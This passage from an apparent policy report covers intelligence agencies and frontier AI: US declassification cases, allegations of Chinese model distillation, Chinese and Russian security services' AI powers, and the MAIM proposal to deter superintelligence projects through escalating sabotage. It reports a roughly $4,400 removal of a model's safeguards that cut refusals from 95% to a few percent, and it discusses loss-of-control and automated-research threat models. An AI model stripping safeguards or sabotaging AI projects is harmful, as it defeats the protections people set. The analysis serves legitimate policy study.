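| A way into a foreign network | The rival closes it | Until the agency loses access anyway | Nothing |
| Test questions | Developers train on them | Until the agency replaces them | A few retired examples |
| Rules and thresholds of a test | Some developers aim just below the line | As long as the rules apply | Nearly everything |
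| Result for a released model | Little, since others can test it | Months | The score and the method |
| Estimate of a rival's progress | May point to a source | A year or two for the estimate, longer for the source | A range, the confidence level and any dissent |

Estimates of AI progress go out of date unusually fast. A December 2026 estimate of China's best unreleased model will probably be of little use to China by 2029, when that model will be obsolete. Under the 2009 classification order, officials could still keep the estimate secret for 10 to 25 years. If they released such estimates after three years, with the sources removed, voters could judge the officials who had relied on them while some of those officials were still in office.

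### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

Strategic declassification is the deliberate release of secret intelligence to influence rivals, allies or the public. In mid-October 2021 intelligence officials told Biden that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Jon Finer, the deputy national security adviser, said in a talk reported by AFCEA, a defence industry association, that many people in the administration doubted it at first. Biden sent William Burns, the CIA's director, to Moscow to warn President Vladimir Putin that the United States knew. American officials then showed allies more of the evidence, but France and Germany were sceptical, and Biden told his staff to share more.

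*Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) describes how officials at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, found commercial satellite photographs of the same Russian troops that American spy satellites had seen. They gave the photographs and some of the secret briefing to *The Washington Post*, which published the story on 3 December.

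Biden made the basic decision to go public, as Jones explains, but a routine soon developed for individual releases. White House staff proposed a fact that served one of the president's aims. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, approved about two-thirds of the proposals. An office of fewer than 10 people under the Director of National Intelligence then agreed on the wording with the agency that had collected the secret. Agency heads sometimes had to approve it too. The intelligence had to support a high-confidence judgment, and Sullivan said intelligence professionals made the final decision.

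These rules were sensible. Officials also filled in a form that recorded who wanted the release, the proposed wording, the source and the justification. None of those entries covered contrary evidence. The agencies could protect their sources and reject a false statement, but the White House chose the subject and timing of releases.

On 3 February 2022 US officials said that Russia was planning to stage a fake attack, film it and use it as an excuse to invade. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence, the State Department's spokesman repeated the claim without giving any. On 18 February an explosion in Donetsk, a city held by pro-Russian separatists, led local leaders to ask Moscow for help, but the warnings had already discredited the pretext. John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, later claimed that the disclosures had delayed the invasion by at least a week,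 though outsiders cannot easily check this.

Russia invaded anyway on 24 February. The releases had prepared allies to respond together but had not deterred the invasion. Later releases also had mixed results, according to Calabresi. Finer credited them with stopping Russian arms deals with China and Iran, but months of disclosures did not stop North Korea from arming Russia. In September 2023 officials revealed that Serbia was massing troops near Kosovo, and the troops began to withdraw within days. But European diplomats had also pressed Serbia, and Britain had announced it would send more soldiers to Kosovo.

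The Ukraine warnings became believable because so much of the evidence was visible. Dylan and Maguire, in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, point to the field hospitals and bridging equipment near the border, which left little doubt about Russia's intentions. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, adds that the public had more good open evidence about Russia's forces than ever before. A laboratory about to automate AI research need not produce any comparable evidence that a commercial satellite could photograph.

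### Powell at the Security Council

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. He played recordings of intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs. He also described mobile weapons laboratories, based on claims by the engineer codenamed Curveball, and said that "solid sources" supported every statement.

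Powell had prepared carefully. He had spent several days at the CIA going through drafts, and his own department's analysts had challenged 38 claims, most of which he removed or changed. The remaining evidence failed because the underlying estimate was wrong. A careful clearance procedure stops officials from exaggerating what the agencies believe, but it doesn't correct the agencies' own mistakes. The high-confidence rule that Biden's staff used would not have helped much either, because the agencies had expressed high confidence in the 2002 estimate that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes.

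Powell's audience had less evidence to judge by than Biden's. Anyone could buy pictures of Russian tanks, and would see within weeks whether the tanks crossed the border. Powell's photographs showed buildings and lorries that meant little without an analyst's labels. But UN inspectors were working in Iraq and could check some of his claims. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the council that his inspectors had found no sign of Iraq reviving its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks.

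### Giving secrets to inspectors

*Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that governments often know another country is breaking a rule but stay silent to protect their sources. An international body can solve this problem if it can keep the intelligence it receives confidential. It can use that intelligence to decide where to look, then announce what its own staff found.

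The IAEA did something like this in February 1993, when its director, Hans Blix, showed its governing board American satellite photographs in a closed meeting. The photographs showed two North Korean sites that seemed to contain hidden nuclear waste. His inspectors already had laboratory results that contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made, so the board did not have to rely on American evidence alone. North Korea refused to open the sites and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

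Carnegie and Carson also warn that countries with the best intelligence gain influence, because they decide which violations the inspectors hear about. An AI body that depended on American tips might investigate Chinese laboratories thoroughly and American ones hardly at all. No such body exists, and one would need its own right to inspect before it could do what the IAEA did in 1993. Until then, American agencies could give allied testers a tip about a released Chinese model and let them publish their own results.

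### Official claims about Chinese AI

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model almost as good as the best American ones at the time. The company had reported that the computing to train V3, the model R1 was based on, cost about $5.6 million. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, soon said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (trained its own models on their answers), but he did not publish the evidence.

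That April a House committee on competition with China put the American lead in AI at about three months, not the often-cited 18, and judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. In June an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. Some of the official's evidence came from Chinese procurement records, which outsiders could look for, but the official would not explain how the government knew the rest.

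In February 2026 the American company Anthropic gave more precise figures, reporting that three Chinese laboratories had opened over 24,000 fake accounts and sent more than 16 million requests to its model Claude (Just Security). Toner (2026), a researcher on US-China competition who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies.

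That month Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation and promised to share intelligence about their tactics with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The American companies would therefore learn more about those tactics than the public would.

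The most detailed official release came on 8 September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) pointed out that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed it. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

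The agencies also advised American companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

Two congressional reports followed in November. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission posted its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) online on 18 November, with a chapter on China's AI industry from chips to model weights. Two days later the Republican chairmen of two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen drew on company documents and classified briefings and put some material in a classified annex.

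### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the agencies' dates. The September advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of them came out after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Neither could have helped to train the R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong period. The mistake doesn't disprove the distillation, but it shows why readers need more than a list. Most of the records that could settle the matter belong to the American companies.

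Claims about open-weight models are easier to test. The House Homeland Security Committee cited a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu was the best open-weight model yet at hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that House investigators put the cost of removing most of the model's safeguards at about $4,400, and that the removal cut its refusals from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. A university laboratory could repeat both experiments. Outsiders sometimes make discoveries before government agencies do, as when an independent developer found that the coding company Anysphere had built its main model on one from Moonshot AI.

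The size of China's lag is harder to establish. Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The House chairmen wrote in November that nobody could still assume a safe six-month gap in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Both can be right, because the first is an average over several years and the second concerns particular skills in late 2026. Epoch AI can measure only models it can test, so an agency with an informant inside a Chinese laboratory might have a more accurate estimate.

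Testing a model also cannot show what a government wants from it. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. An agency might have intercepted messages that contradict this, but if it published only its conclusion, Chan would have no way to answer it.

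### Who picks the evidence

An official who chooses what to declassify can mislead people without publishing anything false. Suppose an agency has ten reliable reports about a Chinese laboratory, seven describing delays and three describing breakthroughs. If it releases only the three about breakthroughs, every statement could pass the high-confidence rule, but readers would overestimate the laboratory's progress.

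Agencies also choose when to publish. The September advisory appeared shortly before the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was due to discuss AI security with Chinese officials. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* (2026) said the talks probably explained the timing. The accusations could still be true. But while the government described Chinese companies' methods in detail, it refused, in a lawsuit, to release any of 30 records about its own framework for reviewing AI models.

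The safeguards depend on who holds office, because Sullivan's practice of leaving the last word to intelligence professionals was never law. A former CIA official told Calabresi that declassification would be a dangerous weapon in the wrong hands. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released a secret congressional report attacking the agencies' finding that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. *The Washington Post* reported that she had overridden CIA officials who wanted more of the report to stay secret.

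Congress could reduce the problem by requiring answers to the same questions every year, whether or not they suited the administration. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jon Husted and the Democrat Mark Warner, would require four annual reports on Chinese AI, with an optional classified annex. The public part would have to cover how many AI chips China makes and how widely its technology has spread, unless that would expose secrets. The bill would also require a comparison of Chinese and American models' ability to hack and to automate AI research, but officials could put that comparison, which matters most to the debate, in the annex. Dang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that House appropriators have asked the State Department for a similar comparison based on "independent, publicly available benchmarks". Outsiders could repeat that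 comparison.

Someone who did not choose the evidence could also check whether a release fairly represents the secret material behind it. For *Beijing's AI Playbook*, Democrats on the two House committees should be able to read the classified annex and state publicly whether it supports the chairmen's findings, without revealing its contents. They will have the majority from January 2027 and could then order a new report if the annex does not support the findings.

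## Security services and AI in China and Russia, 2017 to 2026

Chinese and Russian security services face far fewer outside checks than American ones, but they do not necessarily run AI policy. In China, civilian regulators decide which AI services the public can use, and the main spy agency has less formal authority over new models than the NSA has in the United States. Russia's main security service has a more formal role because it helps approve technology for government use.

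China's Ministry of State Security spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home, so it does much of the work of both the CIA and the FBI. Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the Soviet KGB, deals chiefly with domestic security and leaves most foreign spying to other agencies. Some claims about their roles in AI are based on published laws, others on anonymous sources, and others on guesswork.

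### China's duty to assist

Article 7 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets the agencies demand this help. Their officers can also enter restricted premises, question people, read files and take over buildings or communications equipment, although they must pay for any losses. If someone obstructs the officers' work, the authorities can detain that person for up to 15 days, or prosecute if the obstruction is a crime.

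Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, argued that the law had moved citizens' duties from defence to offence. An earlier counter-espionage law had mainly required them to help stop foreign spies, but under the new law they might have to help China spy. He pointed out that the new law does not define intelligence work or explain how obstructing an officer differs from failing to help. It also does not give anyone an explicit right to refuse.

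Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, disagreed in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024). He doubted that Article 7 was meant to make people gather or share information, since it has no penalty of its own. Under Article 11, agencies should collect information about foreign-backed conduct that endangers China, which sounds more like counter-espionage than permission to take any company's data. But Daum accepted that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request, whatever the law meant.

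The drafting history of China's intelligence law is ambiguous. A May 2017 draft listed enterprises among those required to help, but the final version mentions only organisations and citizens. Tanner thought the drafters had softened the text. Carlsson (2025), in the Swedish briefing *Kinas underrättelselag*, reads the change as a deliberate choice to cover organisations of every kind.

If an officer asks a Chinese AI company for its customers' chatbot conversations, the company could argue that the request has nothing to do with foreign threats. Article 27 also lets it report an abuse of power, and officials must then investigate and tell the company the result. But Tanner found no procedure for suing or for suspending the request during the investigation, and thought companies might have to complain to the agency that made the request.

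Carlsson argues that companies comply because of the party's power over them, not because of any statute, and that the law changed little for Chinese citizens. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, also concludes that the law formalized existing practice. If so, foreign governments worried about Chinese AI companies should pay less attention to the wording of Article 7, because repealing it would not make the companies any safer.

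### Who approves Chinese AI models

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet, is the main regulator of AI services. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. The administration issued those rules with six other government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, but not the Ministry of State Security.

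A Chinese technical standard published in 2024 explains how companies should test their models for 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion to discrimination and breach of copyright. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The pass mark for China's political test is therefore public, while the United States keeps its threshold for models' hacking ability secret. The Chinese process is still hard to contest. An employee of one AI company told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed its first review and that the reason "wasn't very clear".

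In September 2026 China's Cyberspace Administration released a new version of its AI governance framework. It focuses on robots and on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and treats loss of control as a core risk. The framework is guidance rather than law, according to Martin (2026) in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

China's civilian AI regulator and its main intelligence agency both answer to the Communist Party. The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a party commission on cyberspace, which Xi Jinping chairs. Xi also chairs the party's National Security Commission, which is in charge of intelligence policy and coordination under the intelligence law. The Ministry of State Security is formally part of the government but, as Martin notes, answers to the party's top political and legal body. If the ministry and the regulators disagreed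 about a model, party leaders could settle the matter in private. Outsiders would see only the regulators' decision, so they cannot tell how often the ministry prevails.

### What the Ministry of State Security does about AI

The ministry once said almost nothing in public, but since 2023 it has regularly posted warnings on the social network WeChat. In June 2026 it warned software developers that unofficial relay services, which let people in China use foreign AI models, could lead to privacy breaches and illegal trade in users' data (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

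In September the minister, Chen Yixin, described six risks from AI in the Cyberspace Administration's own journal. He put the threat to China's political system and ideology first, arguing that hostile forces could use AI to invent rumours cheaply. He also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. Martin points out that American and allied agencies had issued a similar warning about frontier models in June.

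The article gives little sign that Chen wants to hold Chinese AI back. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, he opens with eight points from Xi's statements on AI and calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the baseline. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented the article as a call for a system to prevent AI risks so that the technology can develop in good order. Chen was repeating party policy, and it is hard to tell from the article whether his ministry helped shape that policy.

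The ministry may also help Chinese companies directly. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) relays a report that Chen leads a working group on advanced chips. The group reportedly collects intelligence on the semiconductor industry and helps companies buy chips and smuggle them into China. If this is true, the ministry influences which laboratories can train large models, even though it does not regulate them. China has published nothing that confirms the report.

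### Who may leave China

In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long restricted travel by academics and by executives of state-owned companies. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) described the focus on AI and on private companies as new. Nobody had explained whether the limits depended on a person's seniority or on their work.

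By late September the limits reportedly covered some spouses and children, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a second Bloomberg report, adds that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether every restricted person's family faced the same limits.

These approvals are separate from the published exit rules that took effect on 15 September. Those rules let officials stop a citizen from leaving for breaking technology export or import controls in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. People who commit crimes abroad that harm national security can face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports the Cyberspace Administration's assurance that the rules target people involved in illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. A Taiwanese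 official quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) replied that the rules legalise practices that previously had no legal basis and give border officials more discretion.

The published rules require a violation, but an AI researcher who needs approval for a holiday may have broken no rule, and has no published criteria to cite if officials refuse. Some people don't find out about a ban until they reach the border. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) cites the campaign group Safeguard Defenders, which counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier. That figure includes all kinds of legal disputes, so it shows little about AI, but it does show that exit bans have become routine.

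The Chinese government understandably worries about losing leading AI researchers, because much of what they know is not written down and export controls on chips or software would not keep it in the country. In April 2026 Chinese officials demanded that the American company Meta undo its $2 billion agreement to buy Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins and headquarters in Singapore, and barred the founders of Manus from leaving China. But travel restrictions could also persuade ambitious researchers to emigrate before they become important enough to restrict. Damien Ma, who directs the think tank Carnegie China, told a Chinese-language newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks".

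Bloomberg's sources attributed the travel limits only to "government agencies" and "relevant authorities". The Ministry of State Security is an obvious candidate because it is responsible for catching spies, but naming it would be a guess.

### Is the ministry's role overstated?

Researchers who study how China makes AI rules tend to assign the intelligence agencies a small role. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes the Cyberspace Administration as the clear leader among the government bodies involved, and traces the influence of academics, think tanks, companies and the science ministry. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, has argued that China's regulators have been fairly lenient towards AI companies because they want the industry to grow.

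In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was also checking whether two leading laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, had passed their users' queries to Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which cites Gizmodo. The civilian regulator reportedly took this up, although a leak of Chinese users' data to an American company would be a natural case for a counter-intelligence service.

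American agencies are more pessimistic. The US government's counter-intelligence centre warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese employees of American companies to help China's spies (NCSC, 2023). That is a reasonable reading of the law, but the warning concerns what could happen and does not count actual cases. The allegations in Congress often concern the Chinese army rather than the ministry. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee devoted an annex of its November 2026 report to the company Zhipu and the army's Cyberspace Force.

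On the public evidence, the Ministry of State Security has parts of the four powers:

- **Judging rivals:** The law tells the agencies to supply intelligence for major national decisions, so the ministry presumably assesses American AI. China does not publish these assessments.
- **Sabotage:** Article 10 lets the agencies use "necessary" methods abroad, and the law does not require them to tell the legislature. No public evidence shows that the ministry has sabotaged a foreign AI project.
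- **Access:** Civilian bodies approve models. The ministry may influence who gets chips and who can travel, but this comes from anonymous reports and inference.
- **Public knowledge:** This is probably its strongest power. China's 2023 counter-espionage law protects any material related to national security interests, without defining those interests, and a secrecy law revised in 2024 added a category of "work secrets" that fall short of state secrets. A Chinese journalist who looked into the travel limits would have little way of knowing which facts were safe to print.

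Sheehan and Zhang could be underestimating the ministry's influence, since they study published rules and the ministry's advice to party leaders is secret. But people who assume the ministry directs every laboratory also lack evidence.

### The FSB's access to communications

Russian law gives the FSB more direct technical access by requiring telephone and internet companies to install equipment, known as SORM, through which it can connect to their networks. An officer needs a judge's approval to intercept a particular person's messages but does not have to show it to the company, so the company may not know about an unlawful interception and cannot refuse it. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that this system did not adequately protect people against abuse.

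Since 2016, services that encrypt users' messages have also had to give the FSB whatever it needs to decode them. In 2017 the FSB demanded that the messaging service Telegram do this for six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused, saying it could not decode their private chats without weakening encryption for everyone. A court fined the company, and Russia tried to block the service from 2018 to 2020. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) that the demand violated the right to privacy, but Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022 and ignored the ruling.

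Security services can also pressure companies into agreements without a public fight. In June 2019 the news outlet RBC reported that the FSB had asked Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, for keys to its email and file-storage services. Yandex soon said it had found a solution with the FSB but did not explain what it had agreed to. Yandex now develops some of Russia's leading AI models, and the FSB could seek similar access to conversations with the company's chatbot. How often it does so is not publicly known.

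### Approving AI for the Russian state

The FSB licenses companies that develop encryption. It also certifies encryption products for government use, as the NSA does for the most sensitive American systems. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), part of the defence ministry, sets most other rules on protecting government computers. Since March 2026 FSTEC's rules have covered AI in government systems. Officials must, for example, protect the models and their data from tampering and prevent confidential information from reaching the developer.

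In March 2026 the digital ministry published a draft AI law that would extend this arrangement. Government systems and critical infrastructure could use only "trusted" models, which would have to meet security requirements set by the FSB and FSTEC and keep their data in Russia. The government could also restrict foreign models. A Russian hospital or power company would depend on the security agencies' judgment whenever it chose an AI system, even if it had no secrets.

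This power over access differs from the NSA's. The Russian agencies would test whether the state can safely rely on a model, while the NSA tests whether a model is dangerous for anyone to have. Russia has less need for the NSA's kind of test because its models are less advanced than the leading American and Chinese ones.

Economic officials lead Russian AI policy. In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin called for a national task force on generative AI and warned against depending on foreign models. In February 2026 he created a presidential commission on AI under Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, and Maxim Oreshkin, a Kremlin deputy chief of staff and former economy minister. The FSB's director sits on Russia's Security Council and reports directly to Putin, so the service can influence him without leading the commission. Whether it does so on AI is a matter of speculation.

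FSB officers have the skills for sabotage. In 2022 American prosecutors charged three of them with hacking energy companies around the world. No public evidence links the FSB to an attack on a foreign AI project.

### Scientists on trial

The FSB investigates treason, which has carried a maximum sentence of life imprisonment since 2023. Trials are closed when they involve state secrets, and acquittals are extremely rare. The people it has arrested include three specialists in hypersonic flight from one institute in Novosibirsk. In 2024 courts sentenced Anatoly Maslov to 14 years in prison and Alexander Shiplyuk, the institute's director, to 15. Their colleagues said in a 2023 open letter that the institute had repeatedly checked the three men's papers and conference talks for restricted information and found none.

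The prosecutors may have had other evidence, but nobody outside can assess it because the trials were closed. The prosecutions affect other scientists whether or not the men were guilty. The colleagues wrote that they no longer knew how to do their jobs, because work that the institute rewarded one year could become grounds for a treason charge the next.

Technology entrepreneurs face this risk too. Ilya Sachkov, who founded the cybersecurity company Group-IB, received 14 years for treason in 2023 after another closed trial. The best-known cases do not involve AI research, but a Russian AI researcher deciding whether to share results abroad would have good reason to consider them.

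Russia also limits travel, but its basic rule is clearer than China's reported one. People who agree to restrictions in return for access to the most sensitive secrets can be barred from leaving the country for five years after they last saw such material, and a commission can extend this to ten. Russia's limit applies to people who agreed to do secret work, whereas the reported Chinese limits apply to employees of private companies because of what they know.

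### Three countries compared

| Question | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | President on covert action; NSA director on the secret hacking threshold | Party leaders on major questions; Cyberspace Administration on public AI services | President on major questions; FSB and FSTEC on security requirements |
| Who must be told? | Committees of Congress, sometimes only eight leaders | Party superiors; the intelligence law names no legislative committee | President; parliament has a general oversight role on paper |
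| Who can stop it? | President; Congress by law or by denying money; courts in some cases | Party leaders | President |
| Who finds out later? | Inspectors general, committees and sometimes courts and the press | Party and internal inspectors; rarely the public | President and some prosecutors, who cannot examine the FSB's sources and methods |

The American, Chinese and Russian systems look most alike to the people and companies they put under pressure. An American developer cannot see the NSA's threshold, a Chinese researcher cannot see the criteria for a travel permit, and a Russian physicist may not know which published fact the FSB will treat as secret. All three governments vet people who handle secrets. Americans with clearances must report foreign trips and usually need approval for them, but someone who ignores the rule would normally lose the clearance rather than be stopped at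 the airport.

The countries differ much more in what a person can do next. American companies have gone to court over intelligence agencies' demands for information, as Tanner notes, and a judge blocked the president from revoking Mark Zaid's clearance. Chinese and Russian courts also hear complaints about officials, but they lack the independence to overrule party leaders or the Kremlin on national security. American legislators can belong to a party that wants to embarrass the president. China's legislature has no opposition, and Russia's has none that seriously challenges the security services.

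A free press matters because it can report secret pressure before any official admits it. American reporters wrote that the NSA was slowing the release of AI models, and the agency had to answer them. An American news agency made the Chinese travel limits public. Many of the Russian journalists who investigate the FSB now work from abroad.

DeepSeek and Alibaba are private companies, like OpenAI and Anthropic, while Russia's other leading developer, Sber, is a state-controlled bank. But private ownership offers limited protection, because an owner can resist a security service only with help from someone the service does not control, such as a judge, a rival politician or a newspaper.

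## The proposal to deter rival AI projects by threatening sabotage, 2025 to 2026

Judges and newspapers can do little to protect an AI company from a foreign security service. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) argued that governments could use this vulnerability to restrain each other, an idea it called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A country that wanted to dominate others through AI would hold back because it expected its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

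### How the threat would work

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. A country that alone had it might invent weapons fast enough to overpower even a nuclear-armed rival. A country might also build it carelessly and lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore see any attempt to build it as a threat to their survival, whether it succeeded or failed. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that American promises of peaceful intentions would not help, because Russia would not trust them.

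They think the likeliest route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research. A lead of a few months could then grow very quickly. A rival that feared this could respond in steps:

1. It spies on the project.
2. It secretly sabotages the project, for example by degrading a training run.
3. It openly attacks the project's computers.
4. It bombs the data centres or their power supplies.
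5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step shows that the attacker is serious and gives the other country a chance to stop. To keep this stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to explain the steps to each other, discuss which projects would provoke them, and eventually allow inspections. They also want governments not to protect their own AI projects so heavily that rivals suspect a bid for dominance. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences for a similar reason.

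The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could retaliate after being attacked. Under MAIM, a country instead strikes first, before its rival finishes its project. That decision depends on a prediction about what a laboratory will do, rather than on an event that satellites can detect, such as a missile launch.

### What the agencies would have to judge

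Intelligence agencies would have to find the dangerous project, judge how close it was to success, and advise when to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to hide and most laboratories have lax security. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Even at a known data centre, an operator could use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and run automated research at night.

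The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, identified further problems in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools. A foreign agency would have to judge these capabilities from a distance. A laboratory could also hand over its research to AI systems gradually, so that no single day seemed to justify an attack.

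Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise red line, the point at which a country would respond. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threat. But a country knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas a laboratory that gradually automates its work may not realise how close it is to a recursion, and its government may know even less.

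MIRI also thinks a recursion might move too fast for rivals to notice and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. If MIRI is right, an agency might have only days to detect the recursion, check the evidence and persuade a president.

Inspections would help, and MAIM's proponents expect the threat of sabotage to persuade countries to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It prefers earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. These limits are easier to monitor but would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier red lines might be necessary, but think the threat of sabotage would still have to back them.

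Agencies in the attacked country would have to work out who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence does not depend on identifying the attacker, since the risk of sabotage discourages a developer whoever is behind it. But a government that blames the wrong country may retaliate against it. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects because Russia cannot otherwise compete. If Russia sabotaged an American laboratory during a crisis over Taiwan, the president might well suspect China.

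### How often would the alarm be false?

Suppose an agency assesses five foreign laboratories twice a year, and in 5% of these assessments the laboratory is about to start a recursion. The agency raises the alarm in 80% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented.

In 1,000 assessments, 50 would concern a real danger. The agency would catch 40 of these and miss 10, and it would raise false alarms in 95 of the 950 harmless cases. It would be right in almost 90% of its assessments, but 95 of its 135 alarms, or 70%, would be false because harmless cases are so much more common. At ten assessments a year, the agency would raise about one false alarm a year.

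The table shows how the results change with different assumptions:

| Assumptions | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 10 | 95 | 70% |
| Better sources: alarm in 90% of dangerous cases and 2% of harmless ones | 45 | 5 | 19 | 30% |
| Stricter standard of proof: alarm in 50% and 2% | 25 | 25 | 19 | 43% |
| Political pressure to find danger: alarm in 90% and 20% | 45 | 5 | 190 | 81% |
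| Same accuracy as the starting case, but only 1% of cases are dangerous | 8 | 2 | 99 | 93% |

Better sources reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. With a stricter standard of proof, the agency raises fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Under political pressure, it catches five more dangers than in the starting case but raises 95 more false alarms. A president who saw only the alarms might think the agency had become more vigilant.

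In the starting case, an alarm means a 30% chance of real danger, which American analytic standards would call "unlikely". Even if every attack worked, attacking after every alarm would make sense only if the benefit of stopping a real danger were at least about 2.4 times the harm of a needless attack. MAIM's supporters could answer that national survival is worth far more than that. The judge in the *Progressive* case reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article, but bombing a Chinese data centre, unlike censoring an article, might start a nuclear war. The supporters' argument is stronger for the lower steps, because a false alarm that leads only to more spying does little harm.

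Real errors would also tend to cluster. An agency that misunderstood a laboratory in January would probably still misunderstand it in July, just as one mistaken belief about Saddam Hussein distorted many reports. If the agency then sabotaged the laboratory, it might never discover its mistake.

### Threatening with a secret weapon

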